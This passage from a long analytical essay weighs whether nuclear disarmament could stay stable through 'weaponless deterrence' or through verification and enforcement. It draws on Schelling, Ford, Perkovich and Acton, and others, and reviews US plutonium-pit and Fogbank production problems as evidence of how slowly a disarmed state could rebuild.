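| None | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| The rival has fewer sites | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| The leader builds four weapons a week | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| The leader had hidden seven weapons | 10 | 10 | 0 |
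| The rival needs seven weeks longer to build | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A real attacker would also have to allow for failures. If each weapon has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target, ten weapons have only about an 11 per cent chance of destroying all ten sites. To be more than 90 per cent sure of destroying all ten, the leader would need three weapons for each site, or 30 in all. At one a week, that would take about seven months.

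However, the assumption that every site can build weapons by itself is generous. Suppose instead that the ten sites are five kinds of plant, with two of each, and that a weapon has to pass through all five kinds. The leader then needs to destroy only the two plants of one kind, and it has a weapon to spare. Ford (2011), in *Nuclear Deterrence with Unusable Weapons?*, thinks real weapons complexes are more like this. An enemy that wants to eliminate a missile on a patrolling submarine has to find and destroy the submarine or the missile. But it can stop a dismantled weapon from returning to service by hitting the warhead assembly plant, the missile store, the port or the communications between them, perhaps with conventional weapons alone. Weapons experts told Ford that a simple conventional attack on one American plant, Pantex in Texas, would cripple the whole system. Ford also points out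 that Britain and France each concentrate their weapons work in a single facility.

Drell and Jeanloz answered that modern tunnelling can make a successful attack much less likely. Ford did not dispute the engineering, but he objected that a buried factory deters nobody if its weapons cannot reach the aircraft or missiles that would carry them. A government would therefore have to protect every step from rebuilding the warheads to launching them. He thought this possible but enormously expensive, because it would amount to building a new weapons complex in a different form. Mazarr shared Schelling's worry that inspection would show an attacker where to aim, and he was not sure that anyone could solve this problem.

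If a government has even modest doubts that it could still rebuild after an attack, much of the fear returns. At 90 per cent confidence, its average loss from being caught unready rises from 6 to 7.4, and the tipping point falls from 33 to about 23 per cent. At 50 per cent confidence, the average loss is 13 and the tipping point is 10 per cent.

Missile defences could give the leader's rival more time to rearm. If they stopped two of the leader's three weapons, nine of the ten sites would survive. But the leader might also have defences, and these might stop its rival's first few weapons. Harald Müller, a German specialist on arms control, suggested keeping every country's defences too small to stop the combined missiles of all the others. The others would then have to agree to rearm and fight together, and a cheat might well doubt that they would.

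### Objections and replies

Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist who thought nuclear weapons had made the great powers more cautious, rejected weaponless deterrence because he thought only weapons that had already been built could deter. One can reply that a government deciding whether to break out will consider the arsenals it would face in two months as well as those it faces today. Waltz's objection is stronger for the period before those arsenals exist.

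He gave the example of the "Hamburg grab", an old Cold War scenario in which an aggressor seizes a city before its opponents can mobilise. Once they had rebuilt their weapons, the opponents would have to threaten nuclear war to get back one city, and the aggressor would doubt that they would do it. Experts at the American weapons laboratories also told Ford that an aggressor might plan to finish its attack before the victim could rebuild. But finished weapons do not reliably prevent limited attacks. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, although both Israel and Britain had nuclear weapons. A disarmed state would be worse off than a nuclear-armed one mainly if an aggressor could quickly conquer something vital, because a threat of immediate nuclear retaliation might have been believable in that case. The disarmed state would need conventional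 forces that could hold out until its first weapons were ready.

Waltz also thought that virtual arsenals would do nothing for allies. Even with thousands of nuclear weapons, American officials had worried constantly about whether anyone believed their promise to use them to defend other countries. Drell and Jeanloz disagreed, suggesting that countries without the means to rebuild could ally with former nuclear powers that had kept them. They considered this plausible and effective. But if the United States restarted production to help one ally in a regional crisis, governments elsewhere might start crash programmes. Ford thinks an ally that foresaw American hesitation might become more interested in building its own bomb. His argument seems stronger, because a threat to rebuild is most believable when a state's own survival is at stake.

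Mazarr and Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command systems, tried to answer the fear that the winner of a rearmament race would strike at once. Mazarr thought it highly unlikely that governments would adopt doctrines of launching weapons as fast as they reassembled them. Ford replies that doctrine would matter little if the loser's factories were vulnerable and the winner had a few weeks to destroy them.

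Blair argued that a race would probably pass through a phase in which some forces became gradually more ready. Those forces, together with protected weapons still in storage, would then act as "ballast" and steady the rest of the crisis. Ford finds this astonishing and asks why, if ready weapons have a steadying effect, anyone should give them up. His objection is not quite fair, because Blair could consistently want a few ready weapons in a crisis and none in ordinary times, when accidents are the greater worry. But the steadying effect Blair describes would not help a state that has no weapons ready when its rival finishes its first. Blair also warned that crews returning to nuclear work without recent practice would make more mistakes.

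Ford adds that the danger of losing such a race could influence governments long before anyone won it. A state that expected to rebuild more slowly than its rival would have a reason to start earlier in any crisis. Mazarr thought unequal speeds might be the most serious challenge to his scheme. In a paper for the same 2010 conference as Drell and Jeanloz's, James Acton and two co-authors noted that Russia could probably make far more plutonium cores per year than the United States, because it kept remanufacturing its warheads while the Americans built theirs once and then maintained them. A treaty's drafters could try to even out the speeds, but they would have to compare secret warhead designs, factories, missiles and military procedures, and repeat the comparison whenever a state improved any of them. Without such rules, an arms race would continue as a competition over how quickly states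 could rebuild.

Acton (2016) later raised a more general difficulty in *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability*. He observes that virtual abolition relies on the same arguments about self-help that people normally use to explain why disarmament is neither feasible nor desirable. In his view, it is stable only if states have very little incentive to rearm out of fear that an adversary might do so. That condition is hard to meet when governments expect no help from others, because each will want to rebuild a little faster than its rivals.

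None of the replies deals with a state that wants nuclear weapons for a purpose other than matching a rival's. In 2011 Ford suspected that the argument might be incoherent. According to the argument, governments have nothing to gain from breaking out if others will match them, yet anyone who thinks a breakout needs deterring must believe that nuclear weapons are good for something besides cancelling out other nuclear weapons. The incoherence disappears if breakout is attractive only while the state that breaks out has a monopoly. But a weak state might fear conquest by a neighbour with a much stronger army. If continued compliance is worth −8 to it and an arms race in which everyone rearms is worth −4, it will break out even if it is certain that its rivals will follow.

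Ford said the disarmament movement believed that nuclear weapons serve only to deter other nuclear weapons. A commentator for Foreign Policy In Focus, who favours disarmament, replied that most campaigners had always feared that states would use nuclear weapons offensively. But he accepted Ford's main worry, that relying on virtual arsenals might make nuclear war more likely. Other supporters of disarmament object that virtual arsenals would preserve the weapons establishments, or that countries that never had the bomb would resent the former nuclear powers' special right to rebuild it.

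### Staying ready for decades

A government that adopted such a policy would have to decide what it was preparing to build. A few simple weapons might be enough to threaten an enemy's cities, but destroying the enemy's rebuilding sites would require more weapons, greater accuracy, and perhaps warheads that could penetrate the ground. States that buried these sites to protect them would therefore give their rivals a reason to prepare larger and more elaborate arsenals.

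A government would also have to decide how much production capacity to keep without knowing who its enemies would be. When Ford wrote in 2010, the United States planned to make at most 80 plutonium cores a year at Los Alamos, enough to maintain existing warheads but perhaps far too few to rebuild an arsenal quickly. Engineers at Sandia, another American weapons laboratory, had recently moved production of one component to a new plant and had to revise its design when officials asked for a larger reserve. They recommended planning for the high end of any estimate. This is sensible for each government separately, but rivals would see a factory much larger than that government seemed to need.

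Warheads are of little use without something to carry them. Aircraft would be the simpler option if a government kept the necessary fittings and radiation-resistant electronics and occasionally trained its pilots. Nuclear-armed ballistic missiles would be harder to bring back. A country could convert some of its long-range conventional missiles, but those missiles might also be able to hit a rival's factories before the rival had rebuilt anything.

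Crews and technicians would also need practice, and inspectors might struggle to tell a drill from actual rearmament. An assembly drill meant to discourage a race to rearm could start one if it were held during a crisis.

The greatest difficulty might be keeping people interested. Wilson expected that a successful abolition agreement would make people indifferent to everything nuclear, and that money would go to more immediate needs instead. There were signs of this in the United States even while it still had thousands of warheads. The nuclear test site in Nevada was supposed to be ready to resume testing within two years of an order, but by Ford's account its readiness had long been largely theoretical. In 2007 a B-52 bomber flew across the country for several hours with nuclear-armed cruise missiles that nobody knew were on board, and an air force investigation blamed a loss of attention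 to nuclear work since the end of the Cold War.

Some disarmament advocates hope that governments will eventually forget how to rebuild. Ford replies that they would not all forget at the same rate. Dictatorships might find it easier than democracies to keep funding idle factories and employing specialists. Countries that could once rebuild equally fast could then end up with the seven-week gap shown in the table, even if nobody had cheated.

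### A better tool for reductions than for zero

Many of these problems would matter less if the great powers trusted one another. Ford suggests that the question may be "self-solving", because governments might accept abolition only after relations had improved so much that they no longer needed virtual arsenals. Drell and Jeanloz also expected major political improvements to come first. Mazarr disagreed, and said that states could join his scheme while still seeing one another much as they did just after the Cold War. If he is wrong, virtual arsenals lose much of their appeal, because their great attraction was that they did not require world politics to be transformed.

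Ford became less optimistic about weaponless deterrence at zero during his research. By early 2011 he doubted that it was a good idea and that anyone could sustain it indefinitely. He remained enthusiastic about using the same idea to reduce existing arsenals, as the United States had been doing for years. In 1994 the Clinton administration reduced the number of deployed weapons but kept warheads in reserve in case relations with other powers worsened. The Bush administration planned to rely less on the reserve and more on factories that could make new warheads. The Obama administration adopted the same reasoning in 2010.

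The ability to rebuild is a better deterrent when some weapons remain in service, because they give protection while the factories start up. Ford (2010), in *Is “Weaponless Deterrence” Possible?*, concludes that the potential to build weapons could probably replace existing weapons to a greater extent than it already does. This is unlikely to save governments much money. When cuts ordered in 1991 halved the rate of US warhead production, the cost of the country's weapons complex hardly changed, because most of the money went to keeping the plants open.

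## The case that verification, enforcement and better relations could hold zero

A third group of writers would rather let the means to rebuild nuclear weapons decay than keep them ready. They expect a disarmed world to last if its great powers no longer fear war with one another and if cheats face discovery and punishment. *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (Perkovich and Acton 2009) gives the fullest account of what this would take, and reprints the pair's 2008 paper with responses from specialists in thirteen countries. Perkovich and Acton dismiss the remark that nobody can disinvent nuclear weapons, pointing out that governments have managed to prohibit gas chambers and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer without disinventing them. The comparison is imperfect, since a country that secretly made those chemicals would gain no power over its neighbours.

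### Objections to keeping virtual arsenals

Harald Müller's *The Importance of Framework Conditions* is the most hostile to virtual arsenals of the contributions to the same volume. He calls them a bad idea as a permanent arrangement, because constant preparation to rebuild would keep alive the belief that nuclear war could come at any time, and each state would try to stay a little closer to a usable weapon than its rivals. He thinks the risk of a first strike might be greater than at any time in the Cold War. Virtual arsenals would also need staff, who would have an interest in larger budgets, faster preparations and eventually a return to real weapons. He would consider them only as a stage on the way to zero, with a clear plan for getting rid of them.

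Others in this group do not go as far. Perkovich and Acton expected the disarming states to insist on keeping some capacity to rebuild for a time, and left the details to negotiators. The political scientist Scott Sagan accepts that former nuclear powers would still deter one another through their ability to rearm. His *Shared responsibilities for nuclear disarmament* (2009) calls for enough monitoring that none of them could start rearming without the others noticing. Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, even concedes to Schelling that every responsible government would have a plan to rearm, and denies only that it would rush to carry the plan out.

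### Better relations before disarmament

Müller imagines disarmament in three stages: arms control among all the nuclear-armed states, then cuts to about a hundred weapons or slightly fewer, then zero. At every stage, the great powers would need growing confidence in one another's intentions and would have to act together against anyone who broke the rules, by force if necessary. His model is the Concert of Europe, the system of consultation that kept peace among the great powers for more than a generation after the Napoleonic wars. In a modern version, the powers would treat one another as equals, consult permanently, respect one another's vital interests and give up military strategies that depend on superiority. He does not think they would need similar political systems, because the original members ranged from fairly liberal Britain to autocratic Russia.

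Müller also argues that disarmament would change the states taking part. In 1986 the Soviet Union agreed to admit foreign observers to its military manoeuvres. Experts recognised this as a momentous change, but none predicted that the process would end in German unification. He concludes that it is a mistake to design the last stage of disarmament around today's fears, which may have disappeared by then.

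In *Icon off the mark*, a chapter in a book edited by Sverre Lodgaard, Müller (2017) turns this into a criticism of Schelling's method. One way to reason about a world that has never existed is to start from the present and change one condition at a time until there is a plausible path to that world. This requires asking what persuaded Russia and the United States to give up their weapons. Schelling's scenario removes the weapons but leaves much of the rivalry. Bollfrass also argues, more bluntly, that a stable arrangement between Russia and the United States is "a given" in a disarmed world, because the world could not have disarmed without one.

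That argument seems right about the day the last weapon is dismantled, but it is much less convincing about the world thirty years later. Governments would probably take the final step when relations were unusually good, so relations would have more room to worsen than to improve. If relations between some pair of great powers had a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year, the chance of at least one collapse over fifty years would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. At half a per cent a year, it would still be about 22 per cent. A collapse would bring back the crises that Schelling worried about, even if it did not lead to a race to rearm.

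Recent history is not encouraging. Müller thought a concert was clearly possible in the years after the Cold War. By 2009 he believed that the Bush administration's foreign policy had largely destroyed the basis for one, and he took the Russia-Georgia war as further proof. Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida (2025), in *Rethinking a Political Approach to Nuclear Abolition*, describe a worse situation, in which Russia, North Korea, Pakistan, Israel and several American allies feel too threatened to consider giving up nuclear deterrence. They think better relations and military restraint reinforce each other, but that worsening relations and a loss of restraint do too. If they are right, a decline in relations could lead governments to rearm even after reaching zero.

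Müller could answer that some improvements in relations last. France and Germany fought three wars between 1870 and 1945, and neither now prepares for a fourth. However, they reconciled inside an alliance with a much stronger power that guaranteed the security of both. No outside power could do that for the United States, Russia and China.

### Making a violator pay

Even if relations soured, fear of punishment might restrain a government. Bollfrass expects the disarming powers to set up something stronger than today's UN Security Council, so that a violator would face a swift conventional response. Perkovich and Acton describe governments first demanding an explanation, then suspending nuclear cooperation, imposing sanctions and finally using force.

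Sagan gives a reason to expect firmer enforcement at zero than today. Leaders of nuclear-armed states can be complacent now because they can believe their own arsenals would deter a newly armed North Korea or Iran. At zero they would have no arsenals to rely on, and even small-scale cheating would threaten them directly. Sagan credits the argument to Charles Glaser, himself a critic of abolition.

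But greater fear would not necessarily make governments agree. Perkovich and Acton think most writers have worried about what the punishment should be and neglected how anyone would decide to impose it. Good inspectors would tend to catch violations early, when the evidence was still ambiguous. They might find that a state had secretly made polonium-210, which can help to set off a nuclear weapon, but no sign that it was seeking fissile material. Or they might find a hidden enrichment plant that had not yet produced anything usable in a bomb. The state could say it had forgotten to declare the plant, or had only wanted to warn an enemy. Governments would then argue about what it had intended, how urgent the matter was and whether they trusted the countries that wanted to act. The Security Council's permanent members had similar arguments about Iraq in the 1990s and later about Iran and North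 Korea.

Each of those five members can also veto action against itself or a friend. India would probably demand a veto too as a condition of disarming, and Pakistan would probably object. A separate enforcement body without vetoes would avoid this problem, but its decisions might contradict the Security Council's. Penalties could also be made automatic, so that if inspectors found a violation, every state would immediately have to freeze investment and arms sales. Perkovich and Acton doubt that governments would agree to this. A government might fear a false accusation, or punishment for responding to another state's breakout, and its investors might fear retaliation by a powerful violator.

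The treaty would also need rules about leaving it. North Korea withdrew from the NPT after inspectors caught it violating the treaty. The 1925 Geneva Protocol against the use of chemical and biological weapons has no withdrawal clause, but Perkovich and Acton think governments would be more likely to accept strict conditions on withdrawal than a complete ban on it. For example, a state in violation could not leave, and any other state would first have to submit to very intrusive inspections. Sagan suggests that suppliers of sensitive nuclear equipment should be able to demand it back from a state that withdraws.

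In the earlier assurance game, if enforcement raises the loss for rearming alone from 1 to 5 and the other numbers stay the same, the tipping point rises from 6 to 24 per cent.

This assumes that other countries are certain to impose the penalty. The table shows what happens if a government has its doubts.

| Chance that others impose the penalty | Average loss from rearming alone | Tipping point |
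|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 24% |
| 50% | 3 | 16% |
| 25% | 2 | 11% |
| 0% | 1 | 6% |

Enforcement would be easiest against a small state without powerful friends and hardest against a permanent member of the Security Council. It is unclear who would punish a great power. Sanctions on China or the United States would also hurt the countries that imposed them, and a conventional attack on Russia or China would be the major war everyone had hoped to avoid. The United States has the strongest conventional forces, but Perkovich and Acton note that other powers might refuse to disarm unless it cut those forces. Perhaps the only penalty a great power would really fear is that its rivals would rearm too. If so, keeping the most important states at zero would still depend on weaponless deterrence, unless relations among them stayed good.

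Roger Speed, an American analyst, proposed in 1994 that the nuclear powers hand over their last weapons to an international force that could retaliate against a cheating state without facing a veto. Perkovich and Acton reply that governments would do this only if they already trusted one another so much that they hardly needed the force.

### Taking fuel plants out of national hands

Fewer cases would be ambiguous if states did not own the plants that can make fissile material. Mohamed ElBaradei, a former head of the IAEA, warned that another 20 or 30 countries could acquire the means to make weapons in a very short time. Even one such plant in a neighbouring state might be enough to keep a country from disarming. Perkovich and Acton ask whether India would dismantle its last warhead while Pakistan's Khan Research Laboratories were still enriching uranium under Pakistani control, even with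 IAEA inspectors watching.

A group of states or an international organisation could own the plants instead. The European companies Urenco and Eurodif showed that several countries can share an enrichment business. But Abdul Qadeer Khan, after whom the Pakistani laboratories are named, stole blueprints while working for one of Urenco's contractors. Shared ownership also would not remove the risk of seizure that the Acheson-Lilienthal Report warned about, although it would make a seizure more embarrassing and might increase the penalty.

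Submarine fuel is another gap. Under the standard IAEA agreement, a state may withdraw nuclear material from inspection to fuel naval reactors, and some navies use highly enriched uranium. France was already converting its vessels to low-enriched fuel when Perkovich and Acton wrote. If Britain and the United States did the same, they would have to accept larger and noisier reactors and give up cores designed to last the life of the submarine.

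Many states without nuclear weapons regard fuel plants as part of the "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy that the NPT recognises. Sagan answers that the right depends on obeying the treaty's other rules, and that the duty to negotiate towards disarmament applies to every party. He thinks non-nuclear states should therefore discuss limits on fuel production as their part of that duty. They have little reason to accept such limits if the nuclear powers can keep their own plants, so multinational ownership of all fuel plants would probably be the most acceptable rule.

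### Making disarmament hard to reverse

The 2000 NPT Review Conference adopted irreversibility as a principle of disarmament, but for two decades few people considered what it meant in practice. Britain and Norway have since tried to encourage more work on the question. Wilton Park's *Irreversibility in nuclear disarmament 2025* (2025) lists dialogues that their foreign ministries supported in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and announces a fourth. The British foreign ministry also funded a project from 2022 to 2024 at the University of York, with partners at King's College London and VERTIC, which specialises in verification.

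Nick Ritchie, who worked on the York project, does not think anybody can guarantee irreversibility, because a state determined to rebuild, whatever the time and cost, will probably succeed. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) therefore aims for "adequate" rather than total irreversibility. At one end of the spectrum he describes, a state takes its warheads apart but keeps the components and factories. Further along, it also gives up the means of production, as the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires, and beyond that it might accept limits on civil reactors and fuel plants.

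Ritchie argues that a weapons complex is a social organisation as well as a set of buildings. It lasts only while politicians fund it, managers recruit and train people, and enough of the country believes the weapons are worth having. To dismantle it, a government would have to close the plants, disperse the staff and change those beliefs. Perkovich and Acton suggest that governments could stop hiring some years before zero, because machinists learn some of the necessary skills only on the job and their successors would have to rediscover them. Supporters of virtual arsenals see this loss of skill as a danger, but Ritchie sees it as the purpose of the policy. The policy would also remove the staff whose influence Müller feared.

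In *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, a study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein (2025) ask which political, legal, normative and technical measures could make disarmament sufficiently irreversible, and how feasible they are. Ritchie and Walker (2024), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, examine how the Royal Air Force lost its nuclear role. Because Britain kept its submarine-launched missiles, the case is a weak test of whether a country would stay disarmed with no nuclear weapons at all, though it may teach a good deal about dismantling an organisation.

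Irreversibility would make it harder for every state to rearm, so governments would have less reason to expect a race. But an honest state that had dispersed its experts could not respond quickly to a cheat, and it would again lose 20 if left behind. If it could follow quickly, as a virtual arsenal is meant to allow, it would lose only 6. With the penalty of 5 also in force, the tipping point would be 5/7, or about 71 per cent, far higher than either enforcement or a quick response achieves alone. Combining the two is therefore attractive in theory, but in practice the factories that made a quick response possible would also make other governments nervous.

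### Comparing zero with deterrence

Michael Quinlan, a former senior British defence official, thought that relying on the ability to rearm would require a "worldwide and long-sighted wisdom" that nobody should count on. Sagan agreed that nobody could guarantee such wisdom, but replied that a world with many nuclear-armed states needs it even more, and that mistakes would do less damage in a world with none. Each was pointing to a danger in the other's preferred world, so choosing between those worlds requires estimating both dangers.

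One way is to estimate how many nuclear weapons states would use in an average year:

- At zero, multiply the number of serious crises per year by the chance that a crisis starts a race to rearm, the chance that the race ends in nuclear use, and the number of weapons used.
- Under deterrence, multiply the number of serious crises per year by the chance that a crisis ends in nuclear use and the number of weapons used.

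These numbers are invented. Suppose a world with zero nuclear weapons and a world with nuclear deterrence each have one serious crisis every five years. At zero, one crisis in ten starts a rearmament race, one race in five ends in nuclear use, and each such war uses ten weapons. That gives 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 10, or 0.04 weapons a year. Under deterrence, one crisis in 200 ends in nuclear use, but each such war uses 500 weapons, which gives 0.5 a year. Nuclear war is four times as likely at zero, but the average number of weapons used per year is less than a tenth as large.

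The next table changes some of these assumptions and leaves the rest alone.

| Assumptions | Weapons per year at zero | Weapons per year under deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| Half of crises at zero start a race, and half of races end in use | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same, but each war at zero uses 100 weapons | 5 | 0.5 |
| Deterrence fails in only one crisis in 2,000 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
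| Deep cuts limit a war under deterrence to 50 weapons | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Schelling's claim that at zero "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis" is about the chance of a race. The second row shows that even a very high chance need not make zero worse if the war stays small. The last row favours keeping nuclear weapons but in far smaller numbers, an option both Schelling and Quinlan found attractive. If such cuts did not make war more likely, they would achieve almost as much as abolition does in this example.

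The size of a nuclear war under deterrence matters a great deal, and the evidence about it is poor. Perkovich (2020), in *Toward Accountable Nuclear Deterrents*, recounts how General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, described a large exercise in 2018, saying that it ended in global nuclear war, as it did every time. But war games have also shown that political leaders are reluctant to start using nuclear weapons. Quinlan thought that anyone who put a percentage on the chance of escalation was "talking through his hat". His warning applies to the numbers above, which we can use to see what the answer depends on but not to determine it.

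Schelling's side has one important piece of evidence, which is that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Zero has no comparable record. If the chance of nuclear use had been 3 per cent every year, the chance of getting through 81 years without it would have been only about 8 per cent, so the record counts against very high estimates. But with a yearly chance of 1 per cent, the chance would have been 44 per cent, so the record cannot show that deterrence is safe enough to rely on indefinitely.

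The comparison also leaves out conventional war, which may be the best reason to hesitate. Perkovich and colleagues cite an estimate that eighteen fairly low-yield weapons, used mainly against military targets in Northeast Asia, could kill 2.1 million people within weeks, or about 117,000 per weapon. At that rate, the first row of the table implies that zero would save an average of some 54,000 lives a year. The Second World War killed roughly 60 million people, so if giving up nuclear weapons led to one extra conventional war of that size every 1,100 years, it would cancel the saving. But a war with hundreds of nuclear weapons might also damage the climate and cause famine far from the fighting, and the figure of 117,000 does not include those deaths.

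Perkovich had changed his priorities by 2020. He called zero a diversion, because nobody can force nuclear-armed states to disarm and most of their governments believe deterrence works. He wanted them to study the probable effects of a nuclear war on the climate and to reduce the arsenals most likely to cause a global catastrophe.

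## How quickly a disarmed state could rebuild

No state has given up nuclear weapons and then rebuilt them, so estimates of how long it would take are based on countries building their first bomb, American factories that stopped work and later restarted, and calculations about Iran. These measure different parts of the job, and confusing them can make rebuilding seem to take days or decades.

### Which stage sets the pace

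A government that wants a usable nuclear weapon needs fissile material, a design, the non-nuclear parts and an aircraft or missile to carry the weapon. Its engineers can work on the other three while they wait for the fissile material. Once they have it, they must make it into a core, assemble the weapon and fit it to the aircraft or missile. The government must also trust that the weapon will work, perhaps without having carried out a test explosion.

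Let M be the months it takes to get the material, P the months for the work that can go on without it, and F the months for the final steps. M and P run side by side, so the first weapon takes the longer of M and P, plus F. The numbers below are invented to illustrate how this time differs between states.

| State | M | P | F | First weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former nuclear power with hidden material | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 months |
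| Former nuclear power without it | 12 | 3 | 2 | 14 months |
| Industrial state that never built weapons, with enrichment plants | 2 | 18 | 6 | 24 months |
| The same, without such plants | 48 | 18 | 6 | 54 months |

A former nuclear power that kept no fissile material, or a newcomer without enrichment plants, could build weapons only as fast as it could obtain the material. For a former power that kept some, or a newcomer with enrichment plants, the skilled work would take longest. A newcomer would also have to organise that work. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists institutions capable of managing a very large project as a requirement, alongside physicists and processing plants.

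The gap between the first two rows could be smaller. A former nuclear power that kept a working enrichment plant, or a civil stock of separated plutonium, might get its material in weeks rather than a year. A state that had hidden finished cores could skip much of the final stage too. Mazarr's estimate of "days or weeks" is for a similar case, in which nearly every part is already in storage.

### Copying a bomb from its plans

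The US Army took charge of the American bomb project in 1942, and the first test followed in July 1945. More than four-fifths of the money went on the plants that made the fissile material. Physicists had expected the rest of the work to be simple. Mackenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Eugene Wigner advised his fellow physicist Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos, because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them to work on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

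The next two countries to build the bomb had help. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. Stalin gave top priority to copying it, but Soviet designers still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Several British scientists had worked on the same bomb, but Britain's attempt to copy it also took longer than the original project and produced a significantly different design.

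In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) attribute such delays to "tacit knowledge", which people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle or do delicate laboratory work. They argue that if weapons design stopped and the designers had no successors to teach, nuclear weapons would "in an important (though qualified) sense" have been uninvented, and a later government would have to do much of the inventing again. Designers at the American weapons laboratories told them that even computer programs of up to a million lines did not replace human judgement. The United States then had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was shrinking fast.

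The Soviet case is weaker evidence than it looks. Making plutonium in a country wrecked by war was an enormous task, so it is hard to tell how much of the four years was spent relearning skills. An American experiment points the other way. In 1964 the Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and within about three years they had a design that the laboratory thought would work. However, they never had to build the bomb, which is the stage that requires most of the tacit knowledge.

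Mackenzie and Spinardi also concede that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device fairly quickly. Uninvention is therefore most plausible for the small, efficient warheads that fit on missiles. One expert Ford interviewed compared the choice to one between rebuilding a modern fighter and rebuilding a biplane. A few crude bombs that aircraft could carry might be enough to start Schelling's race.

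### Relearning to make plutonium cores

The United States has been trying for decades to recover its ability to make plutonium cores for nuclear weapons, a skill it had mastered. In 1989 it closed the factory that made them, Rocky Flats in Colorado, because of environmental contamination. Officials at first saw no particular need for more cores. After nuclear testing stopped in 1992, they realised they would have to keep taking cores out of the stockpile to examine them, and would need replacements. Ritchie cites a 1990s estimate that relocating the lost capabilities would take at least 12 years.

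Los Alamos delivered its first new core in 2003, and the core passed its quality review in 2007, 18 years after Rocky Flats closed. By Ford's account, the new plant had to meet safety rules that Rocky Flats never did. Its different manufacturing method also slightly changed how the cores behaved, and the laboratory had to show without a test explosion that they would still work. One expert told Ford that relearning the job after ten years had been really hard, and wondered whether anyone could do it after 20 or 50.

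Making cores in quantity has been even harder. Since 2018 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the American weapons complex, has planned to make 30 a year at Los Alamos and 50 a year at Savannah River in South Carolina. Congress's audit office, the GAO, thinks the plan is probably the agency's largest investment ever in weapons production infrastructure.

The law required at least 10 cores in the 2024 financial year, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. When The Washington Times (2025) asked whether the NNSA had met these requirements, a spokesman declined to say, citing classification. The Los Alamos Study Group, a watchdog, reports in *DOE/NNSA War Reserve (WR) pit production commitments and results at LANL* (2025) that the NNSA promised in March 2022 to finish its first core for the stockpile in 2023, but made none that year. By March 2023 its "base" target date for making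 30 a year was late 2030, with only a 50 per cent chance of making that many in a given year.

The targets changed again in 2026. Arms Control Today's *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* reports a February GAO finding that the Savannah River plant would not be complete until September 2035 and would cost over $22 billion. Liang (2026), in *NNSA Holds Pit Production Hearings*, reports that the agency's provisional figure was $25 billion and that its head, Brandon Williams, told the Senate in May that the timeline and budget were not acceptable. In August he announced a goal of 100 cores from Los Alamos by December 2028, but Salem (2026), in *Williams*, notes that he did not say how many Los Alamos had already made. The energy secretary wants Los Alamos to make 80 cores a year by itself as close to 2030 as possible, according to testimony that the Los Alamos Study Group reproduces.

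In October the government authorised full construction of Savannah River's main processing building, according to Defense Daily's *DoE Authorizes Full Construction of Savannah River Plutonium Facility*. The GAO recommended in 2020 that the NNSA draw up a single master schedule for all its plutonium work. The agency had still not done so, according to Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026).

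A disarmed government in a crisis would probably move much faster than the United States has, because the United States had thousands of finished warheads during all these years and a late core did not leave it defenceless. Urgency already seems to be making some difference. Liang reports that the NNSA's deputy administrator raised his forecast for 2026 after consulting experts and changing the "regulatory environment" at Los Alamos. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, accuse the agency of taking safety shortcuts to solve a problem that leading scientists say does not exist. A government rearming in wartime would presumably take more of them.

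A factory that has never stopped can produce a new weapon much faster. The Pentagon announced the B61-13, a new version of an existing bomb, in October 2023, and the first one was ready in May 2025. Berliner Zeitung's *Neue US-Atombombe* reports the Sandia laboratory's explanation that the design and assembly methods came largely from the B61-12, which the same plants had just been making. This variant of a current weapon took less than two years, while an approved core took 18 years after a shutdown, which gives some idea of how much delay an interruption can cause. The comparison exaggerates the delay somewhat, because the core programme needed a new plant and for much of that time nobody was in a hurry.

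In the earlier examples of a rearmament race, a state that finished one weapon a week would need 52 cores a year, well above the 30 that Los Alamos was supposed to reach in 2026. It could keep up that pace for a while with hidden cores, but otherwise it would need a large factory.

### The lost recipe for Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material used in the W76, a warhead that American submarines carry. Fogbank's production plants closed in the 1990s. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) reports that when the NNSA began planning to refurbish the W76 in 2000, it had few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left. Only a small pilot plant remained.

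The agency recognised the danger and planned to open a new plant in March 2005, which would leave more than two years for practice. In the meantime, it would learn what it could in the pilot plant. But the new plant opened about a year late, and money for the pilot plant went to other programmes. In March 2007 the agency found that it could not produce usable Fogbank. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to get the work back on schedule, and the first refurbished warhead appeared in September 2008, a year late. These problems cost $69 million, a third of it for developing a substitute.

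According to Ford, the problem was that the modern process was too clean. The old process had accidentally let in an impurity that improved the material. Nobody had ever known this, so even perfect interviews with the retired workers might not have revealed it.

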